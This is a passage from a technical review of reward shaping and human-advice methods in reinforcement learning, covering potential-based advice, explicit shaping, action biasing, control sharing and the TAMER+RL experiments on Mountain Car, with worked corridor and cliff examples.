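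A gradual change is safer. If β shrinks by 2% per episode, the trainer's contribution falls by at most 0.1 each time. The agent corrects a tenth of its remaining error whenever it finishes, so the error stays below 1, which is too small to overcome the gap of 1.9. But this depends on the size of the gap and the speed of learning, and the policy invariance theorem for fixed potentials does not cover it.

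The designer could also add to Q whatever the lower β takes away, but the sum would then stay the same and lowering β would have no effect. Lowering β is also unnecessary, because in a table the trainer's influence lies only in the starting values, which the agent overwrites as it gains experience.

Changing the trainer model has the same effect as changing β. The cancellation assumes that training has finished and Ĥ is fixed. While the trainer is still giving feedback, each update to Ĥ changes the sums that the agent compares, so its Q-values must adjust. Potentials that the agent learns during training cause the same problem at every step.

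### No guarantee of speed

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent may still take a long time to find it. In the example with the mistaken trainer, the agent's estimates start at 5 for "back" and 0 for "finish", so it goes back. Suppose its learning rate is 0.1 and random exploration makes it finish on its 20th and 40th visits to B. After the first success, its estimate for "finish" is 1, but "back" is still at about 2.2, so it keeps circling. After the second, "finish" is at 1.9 and "back" has dropped below 1.8, so it chooses to finish. Without the trainer's advice, it would have chosen to finish after the first success.

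In larger tasks the delay can be much longer. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose Q-values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If the values start too high and the task is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. A potential that makes good states look bad can therefore slow learning greatly, even though the agent would find the best policy in the end.

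Even ideal potentials do not guarantee fast learning. If the potentials are the best achievable returns, 9 for A and 10 for B, the combined reward in the corridor is 0 for "forward" and "finish", −0.9 for "stay" and −1.9 for "back", so the agent can choose the right action from the immediate reward alone. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used potentials of this kind in a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent starting in one corner had to reach the opposite corner. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

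The reason lies in the first few updates. If all Q-values start at the same number, the agent's estimate for an action rises after the first try only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times that number. In the corridor, with a starting value of 1, the cut-off is 0.1. The right actions bring a reward of 0, so even their estimates fall, and the agent has to try the alternatives before it can tell which actions are better. With a starting value of −20, the cut-off is −2. "Back" brings −1.9, so its estimate rises, and an agent that happens to try it first may keep choosing it.

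Müller and Kudenko address this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. This moves the extra rewards above or below the cut-off without changing how the potentials rank the states. But the potential at the end of an episode has to stay at zero, so the last step can carry a large extra reward or penalty. Early in training, the agent may then rush towards any ending it has found, including a bad one, or avoid every ending, including the goal.

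## Converting arbitrary human advice into a shaping reward

An expert who sets the potentials for look-ahead advice can accidentally punish an action she approves of. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that she could avoid this by also setting potentials for the actions that can follow, but she would then need to know where each action leads. She would find it easier to specify the extra reward directly, such as +1 for moving right.

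Dynamic potential-based advice converts any reward function an expert supplies, written R†, into a shaping reward. The agent does this by learning potentials that produce roughly the reward R† specifies. Harutyunyan and colleagues, who developed the method, claimed in 2015 that it leaves the best policy unchanged, but a 2020 paper that Harutyunyan co-wrote showed that the claim was wrong.

### Learning the potentials

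The agent learns two sets of values at the same time. It learns Q from the task reward plus a shaping reward, and Φ from the advice with its sign reversed:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + η[−R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)]

Here η is the learning rate for Φ, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. This is the SARSA rule with −R† as the reward. The agent then uses Φ as the potential in look-ahead advice, so the shaping reward is

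F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

with the updated Φ in the first term and the old one in the second.

The sign of R† is reversed so that the agent receives the reward the expert asked for. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s,a) equals −R†(s,a) plus γ times the average Φ of the next state and action. Rearranging shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), equals R†(s,a) on average.

In the corridor, let R† be 3 for "forward" in A and 0 for everything else, and suppose the agent goes forward and then finishes.

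| State | Action | Next action | Settled Φ | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | finish | −3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| A | stay | forward | −2.7 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2.7 = 0 |
| B | finish | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | back | forward | −2.7 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2.7 = 0 |

The shaping reward on a single step can differ from R†. For example, if the agent explores by going back after "forward", its shaping reward for "forward" is 0.9 × (−2.7) + 3 = 0.57 instead of 3. Φ also has to track the agent's changing policy, so Harutyunyan and colleagues required it to learn on a faster timescale than Q.

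### Experiments with scripted and human advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues first tried the method in a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent started in the top left corner and earned a reward only at the goal in the bottom right. The advice was +1 for every move right or down. They ran each agent 50 times, with 100 episodes per run. When they added the advice directly to the task reward, the agent got worse with time because it found a loop like the simulated bicycle's. With dynamic potential-based advice, the agent learned much faster than one without advice.

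Their other task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The agent received advice of 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning to. They again used 50 runs of 100 episodes and compared five agents by how many steps, on average, each kept the pole up in the last tenth of each run.

| Extra reward | Best γ for each agent | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
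| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Potential equal to the advice | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Dynamic potential-based advice did best in both comparisons. But the task could not show whether the advice had changed the best policy in a harmful way because, as Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, a loop of rewarded actions is useful when the goal is to keep the episode going. Their method did best with γ at 0.4, which discounts the penalty for a fall ten steps ahead to about a ten-thousandth of its size, so the agent probably learned to balance more from the advice than from the task reward.

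In a third experiment, described by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues in *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (2015), human volunteers watched an agent play a version of Super Mario Bros at full speed, 25 decisions per second. They pressed a key whenever they thought the agent had done something good. They advised it for five episodes, and it then played another 95 without advice. The volunteers gave advice on only about 45 steps per trial, and the agent had to learn a weight for each of 84,864 features.

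| Adviser | Points in the advice phase | Points over the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | −376 | 470 |
| Non-expert | 401 | 677 |
| Expert | 402 | 774 |

Each row is an average of 21 runs. Experts and non-experts did not differ significantly, although the experts knew how the program represented the game and some non-experts did not know Mario. The immediate benefit is clear, but the benefit over the whole trial is less certain for non-experts, whose lead of 207 points is about twice its standard error. The study also had no agent that received the same key presses as ordinary rewards, so we cannot tell whether the potentials caused the improvement.

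### Why the best policy can change

If the shaping reward equals R† on average, the agent is in effect maximising R + R†, which is reward augmentation. In the corridor, "back" is therefore worth 10.8, the same as with direct praise of 3, while "finish" is worth 10.

Once the agent starts going back, Φ adjusts to the new behaviour and the loop becomes more attractive. Φ(B,back) falls to −14.2, and the agent's value for "back" rises to 14.2, which is again the same value as with direct praise.

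Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the problem to the original proof, in which Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the shaping rewards from the first step of learning. All the terms in that sum cancel except −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start. If Φ₀ is 0 everywhere, the sum is 0 and the agent can compare its Q-values directly.

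But the agent also chooses actions at every later step. The shaping rewards from step t onwards add −Φₜ(s,a) to the return, where Φₜ is the potential at that time. In the corridor, Φ(B,back) starts at 0 but has fallen to −2.7 by the time the agent has learned the direct route. Its Q-value for "back" is therefore 8.1 + 2.7 = 10.8, and starting Φ at 0 does not prevent this.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential for states can change during learning without affecting the best policy, because the shaping rewards cancel except for −Φₜ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Bahrpeyma cautions that the agent must use the potential that was current when it left one state and the one that was current when it arrived in the next. The proof fails if the agent later recalculates only one of them. Bahrpeyma also cautions that invariance in the original task does not automatically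 follow if the potential depends on the learner's own values or policy.

The agent succeeded in the grid, even though an agent that had fully learned R + R† would never finish. With γ at 0.99, the 38 moves to the goal earn about 32 in discounted advice, while stepping right and left forever earns about 50. One likely reason for the success is that Φ starts at 0, so the shaping reward also starts at 0 and approaches R† only gradually. After 100 episodes, the agent may not yet have converged.

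Behboudian and colleagues tested the claim with bad advice, which the 2015 experiments had not done. In their two-by-two grid, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a scripted expert gave +1 for moving away from it. A step away therefore gave as much reward as reaching the goal, and the agent could go on to collect more. Over 50 runs, the agent failed to learn the best policy with dynamic potential-based advice, and more exploration did not help. When they repeated the original grid experiment with its helpful advice, the method again sped up learning.

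The agent gets some protection when people stop giving advice. In the Mario study, R† was 0 after the fifth episode. If an agent keeps updating Φ after that, Φ returns towards 0 in the situations it revisits, and the shaping reward fades. A model of the trainer would remove this protection, as it does when its predictions are added directly to the reward.

### Why the correction cancels the advice

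The agent can correct this flaw by adding the current potential back whenever it compares actions, using Q + Φ instead of Q. In the corridor, "back" is then worth 10.8 − 2.7 = 8.1 and "finish" is worth 10, so the agent chooses "finish". In the two-by-two grid, the corrected agent reached the best policy even with the bad expert.

With the good expert, however, it learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Once Φ has stopped changing, the sum Q + Φ follows the ordinary update rule with the task reward alone, as it does in Q augmentation. Q augmentation can still help because its sum starts at the trainer's ratings, but in this method Q and Φ both start at 0, so the sum starts at 0, as it would without a trainer. The advice can affect the agent only while Φ is changing, and during that time it pushes the agent in the wrong direction because approval lowers Φ.

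Suppose the corridor agent tries "forward" for the first time, with R† at 3 and η at 0.1. Φ(A,forward) drops to −0.3, while Q is still 0. The next time the agent is in A, it compares −0.3 for "forward" with 0 for "stay" and chooses "stay". Without advice, the two actions would be tied.

Behboudian and colleagues saw this in their experiment. The potential of one approved action was −0.29 after 10 episodes, −0.84 after 20 and −1.00 after 40. During that time, the agent chose actions with a lower potential than the potential it had used to compute its earlier rewards, which discouraged the approved behaviour. It began to find the best policy only after about 50 episodes, when the potentials had almost stopped changing.

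Adding Φ back therefore restores the guarantee but removes the benefit. A different starting value for Φ could recover some of the benefit, but the expert would then be choosing potentials by hand again.

### Using the advice outside the reward

Behboudian and colleagues describe their alternative in the longer version of the paper, *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (2021). The agent still learns Φ from the advice, but it learns Q from the task reward alone, with no shaping reward added. It then chooses the action with the highest Q − βΦ. Φ is subtracted because it is the negative of the advice's long-term value. The influence weight β starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches 0.

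This differs from action biasing with Ĥ mainly in its time horizon. Ĥ predicts the trainer's reaction to one action, while −Φ adds up the approval the agent can expect later, so loops are possible again for a while. In the corridor with R† at 3, the agent goes back from B until β drops below about 0.70. If β falls to 0 over 100 episodes, this takes 30 episodes, and a step limit has to end the ones in which the agent circles.

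After β reaches 0, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner. Its Q-values converge to the correct values as long as it keeps trying every action and gradually reduces its exploration. The expert's choice of R† doesn't affect these final values because the advice has been removed.

In the two-by-two grid, the agent with the bad expert found the best policy soon after the expert's influence ended, even when β took 50 episodes to reach 0. Good advice helped only slightly because the task was so easy. It helped more in the 20-by-20 grid, the pole-balancing task and Mountain Car, where explicit shaping learned faster than SARSA without advice, while the corrected version of the 2015 method did not.

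Behboudian and colleagues tuned the speed of fading separately for each task. In the two-by-two grid, the best choice was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the trainer is cannot make that choice in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

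### Taking the added reward back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) were working on intrinsic motivation, in which an agent rewards itself, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. Their paper, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, accepts the criticism of the 2015 method and proposes a simpler conversion. The agent receives the extra rewards as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step, the method subtracts all of them, each increased to make up for discounting.

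Suppose the corridor agent earns 3 in praise for "forward" and then finishes. On the last step it loses 3/0.9 = 3.33, so its return is 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 3.33) = 9, the same as without praise. If it circles once before finishing, it loses 7.45 on the last step and its return is 7.29, again the same as without praise.

The proof requires that the extra reward for a step not depend on the agent's later actions. A finished trainer model meets this condition because Ĥ(s,a) depends only on the current state and action. A trainer may violate it by waiting to see how a move turns out before judging it.

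Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in a small grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The extra reward was largest for places the agent had not yet visited in that episode. In the setting where this reward changed the best policy most often, the agent converged after 1.26 million steps with the converted reward and 6.07 million with the original. It then took 51 moves per episode with the converted reward and 62 with the original. In the setting where the extra reward rarely changed the best policy, the agent converged sooner with the original.

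These results are for a version that subtracts the average extra reward at each step. Without the subtraction, the agent did not converge in two of the three settings, although the same theorem covers both versions. Steady positive rewards followed by a large deduction can at first teach the agent that states near the end of an episode, including those near the goal, are bad.

The deduction also grows rapidly with the length of the episode. If the corridor agent circles for 100 steps while earning 3 for each "forward", it loses about 535,000 on the last step. This amount is correct because discounting makes a loss 99 steps away count for very little at the start. But learning from such a large number can easily distort the agent's other estimates.

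The agent can avoid the huge deduction by subtracting each extra reward sooner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the conversion to any schedule that subtracts every extra reward exactly once by the end of the episode. Subtracting each one after one step is the same as using look-back advice with R† as the potential, so experts could already specify a reward directly with that 2003 method. Look-back advice avoids the problem with the 2015 method because the deduction for "forward" is the same whatever the agent does next.

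### Correcting only the rewards that change the choice

All these conversions remove the effect of the advice on an action's total return. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, argue that the guarantee doesn't require this. Extra rewards can make some actions more valuable than others, as long as the set of best actions stays the same as in the original task.

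Their method keeps separate estimates of the returns from the task reward and the extra reward. It changes the extra reward only when that reward would alter the agent's choice. In the corridor, the praise for "forward" is harmless by itself, but it raises the value of "back" to 10.8. The method subtracts slightly more than 0.8 from the reward for "back", enough to make "finish" the better choice, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. An attentive trainer would have to supply the same penalty by hand.

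However, calculating the 0.8 requires knowing that "finish" is worth 10 and "back" 8.1, which is what the agent is trying to learn. In practice, the method uses the agent's current estimates. These can be badly wrong early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant that phases the correction in gradually. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm will not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

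The comparison used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need an extra incentive to explore. The agent never scored when all of its exploration reward was subtracted at the end of an episode. Subtracting each exploration reward one step after it was given worked best among the delays tested, but still did worse than leaving the exploration reward unconverted.

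An adapted version of explicit shaping faded the exploration reward to 0 halfway through training. The agent did well at first, then got much worse as the reward disappeared, and did not recover. All versions of the 2025 method beat the earlier methods that preserve the best policy, but only the version with the gradual correction did significantly better than the unconverted reward (20 runs of each, p = 0.038).

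Of these experiments, only the Mario study used human signals, and it tested the method with the flawed guarantee. Behboudian and colleagues scripted their advice, and the experiments on intrinsic motivation used exploration rewards. Results with exploration rewards may not apply to human feedback, because these rewards usually shrink as the agent revisits a state, while a trainer model can predict the same praise every time. People can also contradict themselves, and Harutyunyan and colleagues warned in 2015 that inconsistent advice makes it harder to show that Φ settles. They left that problem for later work.

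## Using the trainer's judgement only to choose actions

A designer can also use the trainer's signals only to influence which actions the agent chooses, so that the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. Two methods work this way, and Knox and Stone describe both as guiding exploration towards the actions the trainer favours.

In action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) but leaves out the second term when it updates Q. Q augmentation uses the sum in the updates as well. In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability p, and otherwise chooses as it would without a trainer. Knox and Stone set p equal to β, capped at 1.

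Suppose the corridor's trainer wrongly approves of going back from B, so that βĤ(B,back) is 5, and the agent's Q-values are accurate. Under action biasing, the agent compares 10 for "finish" with 8.1 + 5 = 13.1 for "back" and goes back every time. Under control sharing with p = 0.5, it goes back on half its visits, whatever the Q-values are.

### Where the two methods came from

Neither method began with human feedback. Knox and Stone trace action biasing to *Heuristically Accelerated Q–Learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2004). This algorithm uses a heuristic (a rule of thumb about which action to prefer) in place of Ĥ.

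The same researchers later generalised the idea in *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (2012). They wanted the bias to be just large enough to change the agent's choice. If three actions have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the heuristic favours the first, they add 0.21 to its value, which raises it to 1.21, just above the others.

In Mountain Car, the heuristic was to push the car in whichever direction it was already moving. Averaged over 30 training sessions, the best solution took 430 steps with plain Q-learning and 115 with the heuristic added. For SARSA(λ), the heuristic reduced the average from 171 steps to 119. The heuristic was good, so this experiment does not show how the agent performs when given bad advice.

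A bias calculated in this way also always outweighs what the agent has learned from experience. If the heuristic favours "back" in B, the bias grows to 1.91 as the agent learns the true gap of 1.9, and the agent keeps going back. If the bias instead comes from a trainer model with fixed predictions, the agent overrides it wherever the learned gap exceeds the bias.

Control sharing is equivalent to a policy-reuse strategy that Fernández and Veloso introduced in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006). Their agent had already solved one task and was learning another in the same surroundings. At each step it followed the old policy with probability ψ, and otherwise applied an ε-greedy rule to its Q-values for the new task.

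They tested this on a simulated robot in a 24-by-21 grid of rooms, where the robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal within 100 steps. When the old policy led to a goal in the same room as the new goal, the average discounted reward per episode passed 0.15 within 100 episodes. When the old policies were for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. These averages include the steps on which the old policy was in control, so a low score may reflect bad guidance as well as slow learning.

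### Why the learned values should stay correct

Both methods leave the task reward unchanged, so the task's best policies stay the same. An off-policy learner such as Q-learning reaches the correct Q-values even when something else chooses its actions, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Once the Q-values are correct, the greedy policy is optimal.

Bianchi and colleagues proved that Q-learning still converges when a heuristic influences only the choice of actions, provided the task has finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and predictable outcomes. The heuristic does not appear in the update rule, so it can affect convergence only through the actions the agent tries, and random exploration under an ε-greedy rule keeps the agent trying all of them. Standard results for Q-learning also allow random outcomes if the learning rate shrinks suitably. The theorem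 does not cover Bianchi and colleagues' own experiments, which used continuous states and approximate values.

The premise about the reward holds because praise never enters the Q-values, so the agent cannot come to value a loop for the praise it would collect there. A programming mistake can still let the trainer's judgement affect the Q-values. Q-learning's update should use the highest Q-value in the next state. If the program instead uses the Q-value of the action that the biased rule would choose, which in B is "back", the +10 for finishing no longer reaches A. The agent then learns the value of its guided behaviour, as SARSA does by design.

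### When the learner is on-policy

SARSA's update uses the Q-value of the agent's next action, which the trainer helps to choose. Bianchi and colleagues state their theorem for a class of algorithms that includes a version of SARSA, but their argument does not apply to that version while the heuristic is still active.

In the corridor, control sharing lowers the Q-values but doesn't change how the actions rank. When it forces "back" on half the visits to B, Q(A,forward) falls to about 7.6, as in the earlier example, which lowers Q(B,back) from 8.1 to about 6.8.

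A task with a cliff edge can reverse this. An agent chooses between a short path and a detour that is one step longer. The short path leads to the edge of a cliff, where one more step reaches the goal for +10 and a step to the side ends the episode with −10. The detour avoids the edge. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the short path is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the detour 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Now suppose the trainer model takes control only at the edge, where it does so half the time and always steps off. Being at the edge is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

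| Learner | Value of short path | Value of detour | Greedy choice | Average return with interference | Return of greedy choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 8.1 | short path | 0 | 9 |
| SARSA | 0 | 8.1 | detour | 8.1 | 8.1 |

SARSA has learned a policy that suits an agent that a faulty trainer model can push off a cliff, but it is the wrong policy for the original task. Q-learning takes the short path, which is right for the original task, but it falls half the time because its values are calculated as if the agent will be in full control at the edge.

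Even infrequent interference can change SARSA's choice. If the agent steps off with probability q, the short path is worth 0.9 × (10 − 20q), so the detour becomes better once q exceeds 5%. The agent's own exploration contributes to q. With two actions at the edge, choosing at random more than 10% of the time makes the detour better even without a trainer.

If the interference stops, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has to take the short path and reach the goal at least 22 times before its estimate for that path rises from 0 to above 8.1. Because the agent now prefers the detour, it takes the short path only when it explores.

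The condition is therefore stricter for on-policy learners, which *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) studies. For SARSA to reach the optimal values, the agent must keep trying every action while its choices become greedy with respect to Q. A permanent bias prevents the choices from becoming greedy. Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ) in their experiments, so fading the trainer's influence mattered for learning correct values as well as for good behaviour.

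On-policy learning can also limit the harm from a bad bias. Suppose βĤ(B,back) stays at 5 and a SARSA agent with initially accurate values starts circling. The values of "forward" and "back" both fall as the agent learns that they lead to more circling. After about 50 circles at a learning rate of 0.1, the value of "back" is below 5, so its total with the trainer's 5 added is below 10, and the agent finishes. Success then raises the value of "forward" again, and exploration passes the increase on to "back", so the circling can return. A Q-learning agent with accurate values keeps circling, because its value for "back" never drops.

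### Actions the agent never tries

A trainer model can also keep the agent from trying some actions. If the mistaken trainer always sends the corridor agent back from B, Q-values that start at 0 stay at 0. Under action biasing without random exploration, shrinking the bias does not help, because even a bias of 0.001 determines the choice between two actions whose Q-values are both 0. If a schedule reduces β to exactly 0, the two actions are at least tied.

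Random exploration solves the problem here, just as it can break a loop of praise. But in a large task, the agent may need a very unlikely sequence of random actions to reach the reward. The convergence theorem still applies, but convergence could take far too long.

Control sharing can remove exploration entirely because, in Knox and Stone's definition, the agent explores only when the learner is choosing. With p at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, 1% of actions are random, compared with 10% under action biasing with an ε-greedy rule. If β starts at 2 and shrinks by 2% per episode, p stays at its maximum of 1 for 35 episodes, and the learner chooses no actions during that time. With the mistaken trainer and no step limit, the corridor agent would never finish the first episode, so β would stay at 2.

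Starvation can also happen when the trainer gives sensible advice. In the cliff task, a cautious trainer might approve of the detour. If all Q-values start at 0, the agent learns that the detour is worth 8.1 but rarely tries the short path, so its estimate for that path stays near 0. When the guidance ends, the agent keeps taking the detour because it has little evidence that the short path is better.

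Starting the values high gives some protection. If they start at 20, the estimate for the detour drops towards 8.1 as the agent gains experience. Even with a bias of 5 added, it eventually falls below the 20 for the untried short path. But stepping off the edge also starts at 20, so the agent would have to fall several times to learn not to. Knox and Stone started their Q-values pessimistically, which they had found effective in earlier work. An untried action then looks worse than a familiar one, and the agent has no particular reason to try it when guidance ends.

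The learning rate also matters. In his notes on Q-learning, Humphrys describes a separate rate for each state and action, which starts at 1 and falls as the agent revisits that pair. An untried action still has a rate of 1, so in the corridor, a single "finish" would raise that action's estimate from 0 to 10. If all pairs shared one rate that had already fallen to 0.001, the same experience would raise the estimate only to 0.01.

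### How long the agent acts on bad advice

With a permanent bias of 5 towards "back" and random actions 10% of the time, an agent with perfect Q-values finishes on only one in 20 visits to B. Its average return from B is about 2.1, whereas an agent with the same exploration and no trainer would average about 9.9.

Bianchi and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss from a heuristic. When the heuristic is added to Q, the agent prefers a worse action only if that action's bias exceeds the better action's by at least the difference in their values. The loss at any choice is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest bias. In the corridor that limit is 5, and the actual loss is 1.9.

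This bound does not limit the total return the agent gives up. An agent that always goes back loses 1.9 each time it visits B, and the losses add up to 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10, which is everything it could have earned from B. The bound also uses the agent's current estimates, so if an estimate is wrong, the true loss at a single choice can exceed the bound.

The designer can remove the bad behaviour by annealing β. If the bias starts at 5 and shrinks by 2% per episode, it drops below 1.9 after 48 episodes, and a Q-learning agent with accurate values then finishes immediately.

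Other schedules take much longer. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) lowered the weight in equal steps over 30,000 episodes of a small Pac-Man game, about as long as ordinary Q-learning needed to converge. On that schedule, a bias of 5 in the corridor would stay above 1.9 for 18,600 episodes. A slow schedule suits a trainer who is nearly always right. Yu and colleagues caution that the advantage of methods that shape actions and policies may depend on the trainer making few errors and having enough influence.

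Annealing works differently in control sharing because the trainer's influence has no threshold. If p starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 2% per episode, then after 48 episodes the agent still goes back on 19% of its visits to B. That share drops below 5% only after 114 episodes.

Fernández and Veloso's schedule avoids long loops because ψ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% at every step of the episode. Suppose the old policy correctly goes forward from A but wrongly goes back from B, and the learner already knows the right actions. The agent then has a 44% chance of still circling after eight steps, and less than a 1% chance after 20. But ψ returns to 1 at the start of the next episode, so the agent gets the bad advice again in every episode that reuses the old policy.

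To decide when to stop using old policies, their agent chooses between its own policy and several old ones at the start of each episode, favouring those that have earned more reward so far. In one test, one of the four old policies was for a goal close to the new one. The agent soon favoured that policy, but after 400 episodes its own had become the most likely choice. An agent could choose whether to follow a trainer model in the same way, so the designer would not have to guess in advance how long the model's advice would be useful.

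Fernández and Veloso (2013), in *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, gave a guarantee for this method. If reusing the best old policy earns more than 80% of the optimal return while the agent learns, and the agent's estimates of those earnings are accurate to within a factor of 0.95, its average return during learning exceeds 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the optimum. The theorem limits how much return the agent loses while learning with guidance, but it does not prove that guidance leads to an optimal policy, because it assumes that the agent ends up with one. Fernández and Veloso acknowledge that this may in theory take infinitely many episodes.

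Knox and Stone cite another option from Sridharan, who increased the influence β when the policies from Q and Ĥ agreed more often. A mistaken trainer model would then lose influence as the Q-values improved. But an untrained learner agrees with a good trainer mostly by chance, so this rule may give advice little weight when the agent needs it most.

### A push and a switch

Action biasing adds a graded amount to each action's value, while in control sharing the trainer's judgement either decides the action entirely or has no effect. Over many visits, though, the harm from a mistaken trainer grows gradually with p in control sharing but appears suddenly in action biasing. The figures below are for the corridor with accurate Q-values and no random exploration.

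| Method | Setting | Visits to B on which the agent finishes | Average return from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | bias of 1 | 100% | 10 |
| Action biasing | bias of 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Control sharing | p = 0.1 | 90% | 9.8 |
| Control sharing | p = 0.5 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Control sharing | p = 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |

The jump in action biasing occurs because the agent chooses actions greedily. Under a softmax rule, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's value, the agent would finish on 87% of visits without a trainer, 71% with a bias of 1 and 4% with a bias of 5.

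The size of a mistake also matters under action biasing but not under control sharing. With action biasing, an agent with accurate values rejects the trainer's preferred action if it is worse than the best action by more than the bias. In the cliff task, stepping off is 20 worse than reaching the goal, so a bias of 5 would never make such an agent step off. With control sharing and p at 0.1, if the trainer model wrongly favours stepping off at the edge, the agent does so on one visit in ten, however much it has learned about falling.

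This protection depends on the scale of the task reward, so the designer has to consider that scale when choosing β. The designer can set p without knowing the scale because control sharing uses only the trainer model's ranking of actions. For the same reason, control sharing treats a slight preference in Ĥ the same as a strong one.

Switching between two policies can also produce behaviour that is worse than either. For example, suppose an agent is midway between two equally good exits, each five steps away. The trainer model always goes left, and the learner, which has so far found only the right-hand exit, always goes right. Either policy alone would reach an exit in five steps. With p at 0.5, the agent moves left or right at random and takes 25 steps on average.

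Action biasing keeps the agent moving in one direction. If the right-hand exit gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9, the learned value of going right from the middle is about 1.25 higher than that of going left. With a bias of 1 towards the left, the agent still goes right, and its preference for going right grows as it approaches the exit. With a bias of 5, it goes left all the way and finds the other exit.

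Knox and Stone point out that control sharing can also make it harder for a trainer who is still giving feedback to give it clearly, because the agent can take many different actions, both good and bad, within a short time. A key press that arrives half a second late may then refer to an action from either policy.

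## What the TAMER+RL experiments found

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining SARSA(λ), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with a model of the trainer learned in an earlier TAMER session. They called the approach TAMER+RL.

### Eight methods on Mountain Car

Knox and Stone picked two of the nineteen trainer models from the earlier TAMER study, the best performer and one near the middle of the group. They ran every method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run, and measured the average reward per episode over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes. To succeed on either measure, a method had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and an agent that always followed the trainer model.

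The table compares each method with SARSA(λ) alone. The methods in it started with low Q-values, which suited most of them best.

| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | Last 100 episodes | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward augmentation | adds βĤ to the task reward | better | better |
| Extra feature | receives Ĥ(s,a) as one more input | no better | worse |
| Initial training | trains Q to match a multiple of Ĥ before starting the task | better | not consistently better |
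| Q augmentation | adds βĤ to Q for choices and updates | better | better |
| Extra action | can choose "do what Ĥ recommends" | no better | better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Action biasing | adds βĤ to Q for choices only | better | best of all |
| Control sharing | lets Ĥ choose with probability p | better | second best |
| State potential | earns a reward for moving to states with a higher maximum Ĥ | marginally better with one model | slightly better with the best model |

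The later experiments focused on reward augmentation, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over the whole run than an agent that followed the best trainer's model from the first episode.

The gains at the end of the run must have come from the agent learning better Q-values, because the trainer model was hardly involved by then. Under control sharing, p started at 1 and shrank by 2% per episode, so after 400 episodes the trainer model was making about one decision in 3,000. Knox and Stone also ran SARSA(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, and almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 were still ahead of the level it reached.

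For each method with an adjustable parameter, Knox and Stone tried four to six values and reported the one with the highest total reward. This favours the combined methods, because some of the best value's advantage may be luck. However, they kept SARSA(λ)'s own six parameters at the values they had tuned without a trainer, which put the combined methods at a disadvantage. They suggest that this may explain the poor results of the extra feature, the extra action and initial training, which all alter the model that the parameters were tuned for. The extra feature may also have failed because it is active in every state, so one update to its weight changes the agent's estimates everywhere.

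The state potential had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers' signals show which action is better in a given state but give little information about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which only compares actions.

Knox and Stone also noticed that the trainer model's influence faded smoothly in three of the four successful methods, but in none of the four weakest. Action biasing earned significantly more reward than control sharing over the whole run, though the two were about equal by the end. They attributed the difference to action biasing's gentler influence. Because there were only eight methods, which differed in several ways at once, these patterns only suggest a cause.

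### Why low starting values worked better

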